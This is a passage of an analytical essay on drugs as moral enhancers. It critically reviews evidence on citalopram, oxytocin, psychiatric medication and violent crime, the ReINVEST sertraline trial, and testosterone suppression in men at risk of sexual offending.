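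The charge that citalopram replaces reasoning with instinct does not fit the shock experiment very well. People on the drug still traded money against pain and would accept shocks if the payment was high enough, but they gave more weight to pain. A person can use reasoning to work out whether £6 is enough for ten shocks at 73p each, but it is much harder to see how reasoning alone could show that the right price is 44p rather than 73p.

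### After weeks of treatment

People take SSRIs for months or years, and many report that their emotions feel dulled, which is almost the opposite of what you would expect from the single-dose experiments.

Doctors call this emotional blunting. Patients describe feeling flat or detached, with less joy as well as less sadness. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, reports estimates mostly ranging from about 40% to over 60% of patients. In one survey of 1,829 antidepressant users, about 60% reported it, as did 71% of the 953 respondents in a later survey. These figures may be too high, since people with a complaint are more likely to answer a survey about side effects. Depression can also numb people, so the drug may not cause every case.

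Some patients welcome the blunting, especially if they used to be overwhelmed by anxiety. De las Cuevas suggests that the same person may find it a relief during a crisis and a burden two years later. Its moral effects could also be mixed. A father who is less upset by everything may stop shouting at his son, but may also feel less bad about missing the boy's school play.

Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave 32 healthy people escitalopram, the active component of citalopram, and 34 a placebo, for an average of 26 days. The escitalopram group's choices depended less on past rewards and penalties. The team suggests this may be part of what patients experience as emotional blunting. Because the volunteers were not depressed, the finding is also some evidence that the drug itself can cause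 blunting.

The tests of moral judgement and the Ultimatum Game showed no significant effect after almost four weeks, so the greater reluctance to harm that Crockett found may fade as the brain adapts. But Langley and colleagues' study doesn't rule out a moral effect from a month of treatment. It did not include the choice between money and shocks, and with 66 people, it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Crockett's shock experiment.

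A week of citalopram did not make people judge others' motives more kindly. In *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, Moutoussis, Barnby and colleagues (2024) enrolled 74 people, who watched on-screen partners divide imaginary money fairly or unfairly and judged their motives. Citalopram had no significant effect on how often participants suspected an intention to harm, and it made them slightly more likely to see selfishness (*p* = 0.048), although the team had expected them to see kinder motives. If an SSRI makes people less vengeful, it probably does not do so by making them less likely to suspect harmful intent.

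The most worrying study for anyone who hopes to strengthen sympathy with an SSRI is *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses* (Rütgen, Pletti and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, in Vienna, showed 29 people with depression videos of faces in pain, before treatment and again after three months on antidepressants. All the patients started on escitalopram, though 14 later switched to another drug. Before treatment, they found the videos about as unpleasant as 35 healthy people did. Afterwards, the videos upset them less, and three brain regions associated with empathy for pain responded less. The patients still recognised how much pain the people in the videos were in, and electric shocks hurt them as much as before.

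Rütgen and colleagues attribute the change to the drugs, but they had no group of depressed patients on a placebo. The patients whose depression improved most also had the largest drop in distress at other people's pain, so recovery could be part of the explanation. *Downsides to the empathic brain*, a review of empathy in depression, also calls the drug explanation preliminary because the data are correlational. The patients' scores on a questionnaire about sympathy and concern for others did not fall. A person can be less upset by a stranger's pain without caring less about it, and being calmer may make them more able to help.

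One older study, described by Siegel and Crockett, points the other way. People who had taken citalopram for two weeks played less selfishly in a game where they could keep money, cooperate or be charitable. Because the results are mixed, nobody can say whether taking an SSRI for years makes people more or less willing to hurt others. To look for a change over time, researchers could have volunteers make Crockett's choices between money and shocks on the first day of treatment and again after three months. Researchers studying another SSRI, sertraline, have gone further by counting new offences among men with a record of violence.

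### Oxytocin, guilt and shame

Oxytocin, a hormone the body releases during childbirth and breastfeeding, has a reputation for making people kinder. Researchers usually give it as a nasal spray. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, tested whether it also affects the emotions that hold people back from harming others. They recruited 180 young Chinese adults, half of them men, and analysed the results of 162. Each participant received oxytocin, a placebo or vasopressin, a related hormone that researchers associate more with aggression.

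The participants looked at cartoons in which one person harmed another, on purpose or by accident, and imagined being the one who did it. Compared with placebo, oxytocin increased the guilt (*d* = 0.56) and shame (*d* = 0.52) they expected to feel about deliberate harm, but not about accidental harm. Guilt is more fitting after tripping someone on purpose than after bumping into them by accident, so oxytocin was selective in a way that dampening drugs are not.

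The ratings are a little strange, however, because participants in all three groups said they would feel worse overall after harming someone by accident than on purpose. Oxytocin did not change this. Perhaps they imagined that a person who harms someone on purpose gets some satisfaction from it.

Oxytocin also made people less willing to approve of sacrificing someone with their own hands to save others (*d* = 0.51), which a utilitarian would count as a worse answer. Vasopressin had no significant effect compared with placebo. But the difference between the two hormones was not significant either (*p* = 0.174), so the paper's title overstates the results for the dilemmas.

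Oxytocin had the largest effect on guilt and shame in people who are not usually very distressed by others' suffering. If this holds up, it would be good news, because these people need it most. A single dose of citalopram had mainly affected those who were already empathetic. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that everything in their experiment was imaginary. The results may not predict behavior, since a man may expect to feel terrible about cheating his sister out of an inheritance and still do it.

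An earlier experiment that Zheng's team cites had a less encouraging result: oxytocin made women less willing, but men more willing, to approve of a sacrifice that would benefit the person deciding. Zheng's team found no sign that its own results depended on sex, though its dilemmas were about saving other people.

### Kindness to whom?

Even if oxytocin makes people kinder, it may do so mainly towards their own group. In 2010, the Dutch psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that men who had inhaled it gave up more money to benefit their own group in a game between two groups. The next year, they reported that it increased Dutch men's favouritism towards other Dutch people. In sacrificial dilemmas, for example, men on oxytocin were more reluctant to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name than one with an Arab or German name.

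This would be the wrong drug for someone like James, the biased judge. It might make him feel worse about sending a young man to prison, but mostly when the young man reminded him of his own nephew, which is the same problem Bloom saw in empathy.

Other findings suggest that this favouritism is not inevitable. Zheng and colleagues cite one experiment in which oxytocin made people more generous both within their group and beyond it, and another in which it increased empathy for the pain of people on the other side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Their own study did not compare victims from different groups, so it does not help settle this question.

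All these results come from a field with a poor record of replication. Much of the enthusiasm for oxytocin began in 2005, when researchers in Zurich reported that men who had inhaled it entrusted more money to a stranger. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a preregistered replication that had a better than 95% chance of detecting the original effect. They found no effect on trust in the conditions closest to the original experiment. When participants had no contact with their partners, oxytocin seemed to increase trust among the least trusting, but the team had not planned that analysis and said the result needed confirming.

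Declerck's experiment measured trust, so it does not refute Zheng's findings about guilt or De Dreu's about favouritism. But it is a good reason to wait for a second trial before believing that an oxytocin nasal spray makes people more reluctant to hurt each other. Participants in that trial should have real money at stake and decide whether to harm real strangers, including some from outside their own group.

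## Sertraline and other psychiatric drugs in people with a record of violence

Citalopram made healthy volunteers give up money to spare a stranger mild shocks, but few of those volunteers would ever assault anyone. Researchers have used court records to study whether psychiatric drugs reduce real violence. Swedish registers list the prescriptions people collect from pharmacies and their criminal convictions, linked by each resident's identification number. An Australian team ran a trial in which 630 impulsive men with convictions for violence took either the SSRI sertraline or a placebo.

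### The same person on and off medication

People usually take psychiatric drugs because something is wrong, so comparing them with people who take nothing is misleading. The Swedish researchers mainly compared each person with himself or herself. Suppose Anders collects prescriptions for two years out of four. He commits one assault in the medicated years and two in the others, so his rate on the drug is half his rate off it. Combining many such comparisons gives a hazard ratio:

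*hazard ratio* = rate of crime on the drug ÷ rate of crime off the drug

For Anders it is 0.50, and a value of 1.00 would mean no difference.

This design removes the influence of anything about Anders that stays the same, such as his genes, his childhood and his earlier convictions. Molero, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2015) show how much that matters in *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Violent Crime*. They studied 856,493 people who took SSRIs at some point between 2006 and 2009. People taking SSRIs had 2.66 times the rate of violent crime convictions of people not taking them. When the researchers compared the same people on and off the drugs, the ratio fell to 1.19. Most of the higher rate therefore came from differences between the people rather than from the drugs.

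The design cannot control for things that change over time. Suppose Anders's girlfriend leaves him, and that spring he starts drinking, gets an SSRI from his doctor and hits a man in a bar. The SSRI will seem to have made him violent. If he instead stops drinking, finds a flat and starts collecting his pills regularly, the pills will seem to have caused his good year. Drugs are likely to look worse than they are if people start them in a crisis, and better if people give them up in one.

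### What the registers show

In 2012, Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues reported on 25,656 people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which makes people distractible, restless and impulsive. Men's crime rate was 32% lower when they were taking ADHD medication than when they were not, and women's was 41% lower. Most ADHD drugs are stimulants, so this result doesn't fit well with the idea that the way to prevent crime is to calm people down.

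More recent research found a smaller effect. *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries* (2025) compared Swedes who started medication within three months of diagnosis with those who did not. The starters had a 13% lower rate of crime over two years, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. Some of them probably soon stopped taking the drug, which would make the measured effect smaller. Trials in prisons ought to settle whether medication reduces crime, but *A Remedy for Crime?*, a review of such trials, found only one study that reported reoffending, and it had 25 participants.

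Fazel, Zetterqvist and colleagues (2014) followed 82,647 patients in *Antipsychotics, mood stabilisers, and risk of violent crime*. The patients' rate of violent crime was 45% lower while they were on antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe mainly for delusions and hallucinations, and 24% lower while they were on mood stabilisers, such as lithium.

Fazel's team tested other explanations for the difference. If it arose because patients tended to stop their medication when their lives were getting worse, it should have appeared mainly in those who came off a drug, but it was just as large in those who started treatment. If regular contact with doctors explained it, other prescriptions should have helped too, but the same patients were no less violent while taking SSRIs (1.15, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.37). Higher doses of antipsychotics also went with larger reductions. Randomised trials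 provide some support as well. Fazel and colleagues cite a synthesis of five trials, with 403 participants, in which antipsychotics cut the share of patients who were aggressive from 12% to 2%.

In Molero's study, SSRIs were associated with a 19% higher rate of violent convictions. The increase came mostly from people aged 15 to 24, whose rate was 43% higher on SSRIs. It was not statistically significant in any older group, although the estimate for ages 25 to 34 was 20%, close to the overall figure. For sertraline alone, the increase across all ages was 22%.

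It is hard to tell whether the drugs caused this. While on SSRIs, the young people also needed emergency treatment for drunkenness twice as often, had more accidents, and committed more non-violent crimes. They may have been going through a bad time, or the drugs may have made them reckless. The increase in violence was clear only at low doses, so Molero and colleagues suggested that treatment had only partly relieved some patients' illness. The results changed little when the team excluded people who had started an SSRI soon after a violent crime, in case the stress of arrest had sent them to the doctor.

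As a check on the method, the researchers ran the same analysis on diuretics, which are used to lower blood pressure and have no obvious effect on temper. Violent crime was still 20% less common while people took them (0.80, 0.67 to 0.95), perhaps because people collect their prescriptions more reliably when life is going well. This design can apparently produce a fair-sized benefit for a drug that should have none. The 45% reduction for antipsychotics is much larger than that, but smaller effects may not be real.

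A 2016 study by Zheng Chang and colleagues followed 22,275 people released from Swedish prisons, a group closer to the people whom advocates of moral enhancement worry about. During a typical follow-up of almost five years, 18% committed another violent offence. People who took antipsychotics at some point committed about 95 violent offences per 1,000 people per year while off the drugs. The rate was 42% lower while they were on them, or about 40 fewer offences. Rates were also 38% lower on stimulants and 52% lower on drugs for addiction. Antidepressants made no clear difference (hazard ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.43).

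### Beta-blockers and violent crime

Swedish researchers have also studied whether people commit less violence while taking beta-blockers, such as the propranolol that lowered scores on the racial bias test. Molero, Kaddoura and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between β-blockers and psychiatric and behavioural outcomes*, followed 1.4 million users for eight years. The rate of charges for violent crime was 13% lower while they were taking the drugs (hazard ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.93). Among people who had committed a violent crime before the study, it was 18% lower.

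These data are much better than those from laboratory studies because assault charges measure conduct, the sample is very large, and it includes people who took the drugs for years. But 87% of the users were 50 or older and most had heart trouble or high blood pressure, so they were hardly typical of violent offenders. Fewer than 1% faced a charge for a violent crime during the eight years.

The association was also weakest in the groups most relevant to the case for propranolol. About nine in ten users took selective beta-blockers, which act mainly on the type of receptor found in the heart. Non-selective ones, including propranolol, had no clear association with violence, though far fewer people took them. There was also no significant association among the 16,018 people whose doctors had prescribed a beta-blocker for a psychiatric or behavioural problem.

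Molero and colleagues suggest that beta-blockers might prevent violence by mildly sedating people or by weakening the fight-or-flight reaction to stress. The second would be a case of dampening emotion. Violence was less common both on fat-soluble beta-blockers and on water-soluble ones, which enter the brain less easily, so calming the body may be enough to reduce violence. The researchers also note that two small randomised trials in psychiatric patients, one of propranolol and one of nadolol, fit their results.

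However, non-violent crime also fell, by 7%. A slower pulse might reduce violence, but it is less obvious why it would reduce crimes such as tax fraud, so something else may have changed during the medicated periods. To test this, the team looked at two other kinds of medicine the same people took. Violence was no less common on ACE inhibitors, another treatment for blood pressure (1.01), or on antihistamines (1.23, not significant). This is reassuring, but the reduction reported earlier for diuretics was larger than the one for beta-blockers, and I would not put much weight on the 13% figure until a trial confirms it.

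### Treating an illness and improving the healthy

The drugs with the largest reductions mostly treat an illness or improve self-control. The last column of the table gives the most plausible way each drug might prevent crime, but none of the studies measured these mechanisms.

| Drug | People studied | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | How it might prevent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD drugs | Men with ADHD | 0.68 (0.63–0.73), any crime | Better attention and self-control |
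| Antipsychotics | Psychiatric patients | 0.55 (0.47–0.64) | Fewer delusions, some sedation |
| Mood stabilisers | Patients with bipolar disorder | 0.44 (0.28–0.70) | Fewer extreme moods |
| Addiction drugs | Released prisoners | 0.48 (0.23–0.97) | Less drinking and drug use |
| Beta-blockers | Mostly heart patients | 0.87 (0.81–0.93) | Less bodily arousal |
| SSRIs | All users | 1.19 (1.08–1.32) | Weaker distress and irritability |

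Suppose a man with schizophrenia believes that his neighbour is pumping gas through the wall, so attacking the neighbour seems to him like self-defence. If an antipsychotic removes the delusion, his behaviour improves because he now has a true belief and no reason to attack. This is closer to the remedy Harris recommended for prejudice, and is not direct emotion modulation. Now suppose another man hits his neighbour over a parking space and has no delusion. The drug might make him too sleepy to fight, but we can't infer its effect on him from the 45% reduction in Fazel's patients.

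Mood stabilisers were associated with a 56% lower rate of violence in people with bipolar disorder, but not in people with schizophrenia, where the hazard ratio was 1.17. The schizophrenia estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 0.51 to 2.71), so a substantial benefit remains possible.

The distinction between treating illness and dampening emotion is not entirely clear. Only about 40% of the patients studied by Fazel and colleagues had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another psychosis, and the researchers suggest that antipsychotics may also act on anger and hostility. If so, dampening emotion might account for part of the benefit.

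A treatment can still be a moral enhancement by Douglas's definition, but its success in patients does not show that it would work in anyone else. The closest test comes from beta-blockers, which most users took for heart conditions. Violent charges were 8% less common on the drugs among the 1.3 million users with no history of psychiatric disorder or suicidal behaviour, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (0.92, 0.83 to 1.01). The reduction was 17% among users with such a history.

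### A trial of sertraline

Earlier studies had linked low serotonin to aggression, so researchers had some reason to think that an SSRI would help violent men. *Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders* (Butler, Schofield and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of sertraline in 34 impulsive men recruited at courts in Sydney, all with at least one conviction for violence.

 

Twenty of the 34 participants completed three months of treatment. Their scores fell by 63% for anger, 45% for irritability and 35% for impulsivity, and all twenty asked to stay on the drug. But the study had no placebo group, and everyone knew what they were taking. People who join a study just after a court case may be at their angriest and calm down even without the drug. The 14 who dropped out may also have been the ones who did not improve.

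Sneep and Petrykiv (2022), in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and violent crime*, reviewed six studies and found no link between SSRIs and violence in the general population, but a higher risk in young men and in people who had already committed violent crimes.

The full trial, ReINVEST, began in New South Wales in 2013. Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, recruited men with at least two convictions for violence and a high score on an impulsiveness questionnaire. Half were 32 or younger, and a typical participant had nine offences on his record from the previous five years. The team excluded men with major mental illness, and the typical depression score was low. The participants therefore resembled the people a moral enhancer would be meant for more closely than the Swedish patients did, although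 most had some psychiatric history.

Everyone took sertraline for the first four weeks so the team could see who tolerated it and kept appointments. The team then randomly assigned the 630 men who remained to two groups. For the next 12 months, 319 continued on 100 mg of sertraline a day, while 311 tapered off it and took a placebo. Neither the men nor the staff knew who was in which group, although men switched to the placebo might have noticed sertraline's side effects disappearing. The main outcome was a conviction for a violent offence committed within 12 months. Guessing who was in which group could not easily affect this outcome, and the state's records covered all 630 men, including those who had dropped out.

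Courts convicted 72 men in the sertraline group (22.6%) and 70 in the placebo group (22.5%). The relative risk was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.34), so sertraline could have done anything from reducing the risk by a quarter to raising it by a third. The team had designed the trial to detect a fall from 33% to 21%, a relative risk of 0.64. Given the result, prescribing sertraline to such men is very unlikely to have so large a benefit, but the trial does not rule out the small increase in violence that the Swedish registers suggested.

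Most of the men stopped taking their tablets regularly. Just after they joined their groups, more than 90% were taking them at least five days a week, but this fell to 58% by week 10 and about 25% by 12 months. If sertraline cut violence by 30% while men took it, and they took it for half the year on average, the group's violence would fall by only about 15%. That is a relative risk of 0.85, which is well within the interval. Sertraline could therefore still have a useful effect on men who take it, although the team found no significant difference in violent offending even among the men who took their tablets most reliably.

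Doctors can avoid this problem with some antipsychotics and some hormone treatments for sexual offending by giving them as long-acting injections. No long-acting SSRI injection is available yet.

### Anger fell on the placebo too

The trial's results on anger matter more for the theory of moral enhancement than its results on convictions. By week 22, average scores on a questionnaire about anger, irritability and assault had fallen by 25.1 points in the sertraline group and 25.4 in the placebo group, from a typical starting score of about 72. Scores on a second questionnaire, about how people express anger, had fallen by 14.0 points on sertraline and 16.6 on placebo. Impulsiveness also fell by about the same amount in both groups.

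ReINVEST therefore tested the effect of sertraline rather than the effect of reducing anger. Sertraline apparently reduced the men's anger no more than a placebo did, so comparing the two groups cannot show what reducing anger would achieve. The results also don't show that men who become less angry stay just as violent, because anger fell in both groups and the trial had no randomised group in which it didn't fall.

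Even this conclusion is uncertain, because fewer than half of the men in each group completed the anger questionnaires at week 22. The men still attending may have been the calmest, and the scores would not reflect any benefit or harm from sertraline among those who had stopped coming.

Members of the trial team gave a more favourable account in The Independent's *Antidepressant shows surprising impact in reducing domestic violence, major trial finds*. They report that anger fell by 35% during the first four weeks, when everyone was on sertraline, and say that this demonstrates the drug's direct impact. The fall doesn't demonstrate that, because nobody took a placebo during those weeks for comparison. The men who then switched to a placebo still had much lower scores months later. A month of sertraline might conceivably have a lasting effect, but more likely, the men had joined at a bad time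 or having someone to talk to helped.

The fall in anger that had made sertraline look so promising in the pilot was larger than the one in the trial. But the pilot had no placebo group, so it also couldn't show how much of that fall the drug had caused.

### Fewer domestic offences

Domestic violence is the only outcome that sertraline may have improved. Within 12 months, 19.1% of the sertraline group received a conviction for a domestic violence offence, compared with 24.8% of the placebo group. This difference was not statistically significant (relative risk 0.77, confidence interval 0.57 to 1.04). By 24 months the figures were 28.2% and 35.7%, and the difference was just significant (relative risk 0.79, confidence interval 0.63 to 0.99).

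If the difference is real, it is worthwhile, because one fewer man would be convicted of a domestic offence over two years for every 13 offered the drug. The men were assigned to groups at random, the 12-month comparison was part of the original plan, and the estimate hardly changed as more offences accumulated. Most of the difference appeared in the first year, when more of the men were taking their pills. Butler and colleagues suggest that sertraline may work better against domestic violence than against other violence, which has more varied causes and less often involves a heated emotional reaction.

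But the team decided to analyse the 24-month results only afterwards, and a single *p*-value of 0.045 among four comparisons (two outcomes over two periods) is weak evidence. Only about one man in nine was still in the trial by the end of the second year. The reduction was larger among those who had taken their tablets more reliably (0.70, against 0.91 for the least reliable), as you would expect if the drug worked, but the difference between those figures could easily be due to chance.

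It is also unclear which kinds of domestic violence offence became less common. Only about half of these offences also counted as violent offences in the main analysis. The rest included damaging property and breaching a protective order, for instance by turning up at an ex-wife's house. Total violent offending after 24 months was no lower on sertraline, at 34.5% with the drug and 33.4% without it. Sertraline may therefore have prevented mainly breaches and property damage, which would still help victims but would not mean fewer assaults. Or it may have prevented domestic assaults while other assaults became more common. The difference in domestic violence may also be due to chance.

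In The Independent, the researchers call their approach a proven intervention that governments could introduce now, but in their paper they conclude that the trial "does not definitively establish whether sertraline reduces violent offending". The article also reports that 85% of partners saw positive changes in the men's behaviour, and quotes a woman who no longer sleeps with a hammer under her bed. It does not separate partners of men on sertraline from those of men on the placebo, so these reports cannot show that the drug caused the changes.

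### What the placebo group received

Nurses or psychologists phoned the men on placebo every week and met them every month, and the men could call a crisis line at any hour. Staff also went to court with some of them and helped them find medical care and other services. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a paper by members of the trial team, examined whether this support might itself have reduced offending.

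The researchers compared 285 men from the placebo group with 149 who had started the four weeks of sertraline but left before joining either group. In the first 12 months, the placebo group committed 31 violent offences per 100 person-years, and the men who left committed 55. For domestic violence, the rates were 38 and 97. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how often the men on placebo would have offended if they had left too, given their criminal records, mental health and other characteristics. By this estimate, taking part was associated with 37% fewer violent offences and 50% fewer domestic violence offences.

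These differences are far larger than any between sertraline and placebo, but the men did not leave at random. Of the 166 who left, 75 lost contact with the team, 26 lost interest and 12 left for reasons connected with an offence. A man who keeps his appointments for a month probably has a steadier life than one who loses contact, and would be less likely to hit someone even without calls from a nurse. The men who left had more previous offences, and more of them had been in juvenile detention. The model adjusted for both, but it had no direct measure of motivation or stable housing.

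Akpanekpo and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole difference in violent offending, such a hidden factor would have to be linked to both staying in the trial and offending by a factor of about 2.6. A factor of about 1.2 would make the result statistically insignificant, and a stable home could easily matter that much. The domestic violence result is more robust, with corresponding factors of 3.4 and 1.9. The researchers also counted offences from the date of screening, so an offence that caused a man to leave the trial could count against the group that left.

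The team suggests that the support, if it helped, may have left less for sertraline to improve. That is possible, but more than a fifth of the men still committed a violent offence within a year, so there was plenty of room for improvement. This explanation would also mean that the non-drug support was the most effective part of the programme.

A new trial could separate the effect of sertraline from that of intensive support by assigning men at random to the drug or a placebo and, independently, to intensive support or ordinary supervision. If the drug's effect on domestic violence is as large as it seemed after 24 months, a trial with about 600 men on sertraline and 600 on the placebo would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers would also have to measure anger in nearly all the men, including those who stop taking the pills, to find out whether any fall in violence came from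 a fall in anger.

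## Testosterone suppression in men at risk of sexual offending

In the Australian trial, sertraline reduced violent men's anger no more than a placebo did. Drugs that suppress testosterone are much more reliable at weakening sexual desire than sertraline is at reducing anger. The case for weakening a man's sexual desire for children is also unusually clear, because acting on it is never right, whereas anger is sometimes the right response. There is therefore no risk of weakening that desire too much. Sexual desire is a drive rather than an emotion, but Douglas's case for weakening harmful emotions applies equally to it.

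### How the drugs work

The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH). This makes the pituitary gland release other hormones, which make the testicles produce testosterone. Anti-androgens such as cyproterone acetate mainly stop cells from responding to testosterone. GnRH agonists stimulate the pituitary continuously until it stops responding to GnRH, but they first cause a surge of testosterone that may increase desire and aggression. Doctors therefore add an anti-androgen at the start. GnRH antagonists such as degarelix, a prostate cancer drug, block the pituitary's GnRH receptors, and testosterone falls to the level of a castrated man within three days, without a surge.

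Most men think and fantasise about sex less, and become aroused less easily, when they have little testosterone. People often call suppressing testosterone with drugs "chemical castration", although testosterone usually recovers after treatment stops.

### The degarelix trial

*Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) reports a double-blind trial of 52 men recruited through a Swedish helpline for people troubled by their own sexuality. All had paedophilic disorder, a recurrent attraction to prepubescent children that causes distress or other problems. Half received degarelix injections on a single day and half received a placebo. Only five of the 52 reported a conviction for a sexual offence involving physical contact.

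The main outcome was a risk score from 0 to 15, made up of five parts worth up to 3 points each. After two weeks, the average had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 on placebo. The fall was 1.8 points larger on the drug (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.2). By ten weeks the gap had grown slightly, to 2.2 points, and the parts of the score had changed as follows:

| Part of the score | What raises it | Degarelix | Placebo |
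|---|---|---|---|
| Paedophilic disorder | Attraction to children, distress about it, bad consequences | 2.4 → 0.8 | 2.6 → 2.1 |
| Sexual preoccupation | Strong or uncontrolled desire, recent abusive behaviour | 1.6 → 0.4 | 1.6 → 1.2 |
| Self-rated risk | Saying he might approach children if he could not be caught | 1.0 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 0.9 |
| Poor self-regulation | Inattention and impulsiveness on a computer test | 1.5 → 1.4 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
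| Low empathy | Trouble reading other people, antisocial behaviour | 0.8 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 0.8 |

Most of the benefit came from the first two parts. The difference in self-rated risk was not statistically significant, and the last two parts hardly changed.

The score does not count offences, and nobody has checked it against actual abuse. A man with very low sexual desire automatically gets 0 for sexual preoccupation, so a drug that removes desire is bound to lower the total. His score also drops by a point if his attraction to children stops distressing him, even if the attraction is as strong as ever and the distress was what kept him away from children. Karolinska Institutet's headline, *Drug reduces the risk of child sexual abuse* (2020), therefore goes further than the evidence.

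Landgren's team had decided beforehand that a fall of 5 points would be clinically significant. The drug's effect reached this size only among the six men with the highest starting scores, three in each group. Many participants could also have guessed which injection they had received, because 22 of the 25 men on degarelix had a reaction at the injection site, compared with one of 26 on placebo. Those guesses could have affected the results, since the trial relied mainly on what the men said about themselves.

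Two men on degarelix, and none on placebo, were hospitalized with suicidal thoughts, though one had reported such thoughts before the injection. Average depression scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but more than a third of the men were depressed at the start, and the trial was too small for the result to be very reassuring. Liver enzymes rose in 44% of the degarelix group and 8% of the placebo group. Some men had hot flushes. Ten weeks is too short to show the effects of years without testosterone, which can include weak bones. Still, 15 of the 26 men assigned to degarelix wanted another injection.

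### Less desire, or a different desire?

A second analysis of the same trial, *Effects of testosterone suppression on desire, hypersexuality, and sexual interest in children* (2022), examined the men's sexual desire and attraction to children in more detail. On a scale from 12 to 104, the typical score for sexual desire fell from 68 to 33 on degarelix and from 74 to 67 on placebo. The difference between the groups was very large (*d* = 1.30). After ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men on degarelix said they were no longer attracted to children, compared with 3 of the 26 on placebo.

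Researchers had not expected this, because psychiatrists usually regard paedophilic attraction as lifelong. In Psychiatric News' *Fast-Acting Hormone Suppressor May Help Men With Pedophilic Disorder*, the psychiatrist Richard Krueger suggests that the drug may have reduced sexual function in general rather than paedophilic desire. Seven of the 15 men did report no sexual attraction to anybody. The other eight were still attracted to adults, which seems to count against Krueger's explanation. But only two men in the degarelix group had been attracted exclusively to children at the start, compared with nine on placebo, so more men in the degarelix group already had an attraction to adults that could persist. A weak attraction may also be easy to overlook when all sexual desire has faded.

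Degarelix affects more than its narrow target. It seems to have left self-control and the ability to read other people intact, but to have taken away harmless desires, including some men's desire for their partners. Four men on the drug reported relationship problems.

Treatment may also remove a way of coping. Some of the men used sex to deal with restlessness or emotional pain, and their quality of life did not improve significantly when their desire fell. In *Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction*, Winder, Grubin and colleagues (2026) report from their clinical experience in English prisons that old traumas can become more prominent once the arousal fades, and that some men become more likely to harm themselves.

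Karolinska Institutet announced in 2020 that the team was planning a longer study comparing degarelix with psychotherapy. *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy* (Adebahr, Görts Öberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Swedish trial that tests an SSRI alongside therapy instead. That trial won't show whether suppressing testosterone prevents abuse.

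### Do treated men reoffend less?

Randomised trials provide little evidence on whether testosterone suppression reduces reoffending. Cochrane's *Drug treatments for sexual offenders or those at risk of offending*, a systematic review from 2015, found seven trials, all more than 20 years old, with 138 participants in total. None tested a GnRH drug, and only two formally reported reoffending. In the first, one man relapsed after psychological treatment alone, and none of the ten men who also received a hormone drug did. In the second, 6 of 12 men reoffended after psychological treatment alone, compared with 3 of 15 who also received the drug. With groups this small, chance could easily explain either result.

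The second trial also assigned five men to the drug alone. All five dropped out immediately, although a court had ordered the treatment.

Larger reviews look more encouraging. *Does Treatment for Sexual Offending Work?* describes a 2005 meta-analysis by Friedrich Lösel and Martin Schmucker that combined 69 evaluations covering 22,181 people. The rate of sexual reoffending was 11.1% in the treated groups and 17.5% in the comparison groups, a relative risk of 0.63. Biological treatments, which included surgical castration as well as drugs, did better than psychological ones. But when Schmucker and Lösel repeated the analysis ten years later with only the better-designed studies, all 27 that qualified were evaluations of psychological treatments.

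The main weakness of the older studies is that men who accept treatment differ from men who refuse it. Suppose 10% of men who badly want to stop offending reoffend, compared with 30% of men who don't much care. If only the first group accepts the injections, the relative risk will be 0.33 even if the drug does nothing. Doctors add to the problem by choosing patients they think suitable, and studies that count only those who complete treatment leave out men like the five who left. Cochrane therefore called for data on the men who refuse and drop out. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* fairly describes limited-quality evidence that suppression substantially reduces reoffending in men whom clinicians consider suitable.

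Official records also miss most abuse. Landgren and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% of people who sexually abuse children are prosecuted, so a man with no new conviction may still have reoffended.

The drugs probably still prevent some offences, because they greatly reduce sexual desire, which contributes to many sexual crimes. The number is unknown, and the best trial did not measure offences.

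### The programme in England and Wales

In 2009, HMP Whatton, a prison in Nottinghamshire, began offering men medication for what the service calls problematic sexual arousal, which covers intrusive sexual thoughts and urges that a man finds hard to control. Treatment is voluntary, and men can stop at any time. By mid-2026 the service was running in 12 prisons according to *Pathways to Effective Treatment for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offences*, or 10 according to a Guardian story summarised in August by Gibraltar's public broadcaster, GBC, in *'Constructive discussions' with UK over measures being explored to tackle sexual offences* (2026). It was planned to reach 20 prisons in November 2026, with a wide rollout possible by late 2028.

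Ministers have been more ambitious than the clinicians. In May 2025 Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, said she was exploring whether treatment could be mandatory. Her successor, David Lammy, announced an expansion in the north of England that would make medication available to about 6,400 offenders, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government to expand chemical castration trial for sex offenders*. *Pædofile kastreres* (Madsen, 2026) reported that the government was still examining compulsion in July 2026. Winder and colleagues estimate that fewer men might benefit, about a quarter of the 15,000 or so in prison for sexual offences, or 3,750, and that some of those would refuse.

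The vast majority of patients in the programme take SSRIs, which can reduce sexual desire and obsessive thoughts without suppressing testosterone to castration levels, so "chemical castration" is a poor description of it. Anti-androgens are for men with a very high sex drive. Prison doctors seldom prescribe GnRH agonists, partly because of the cost.

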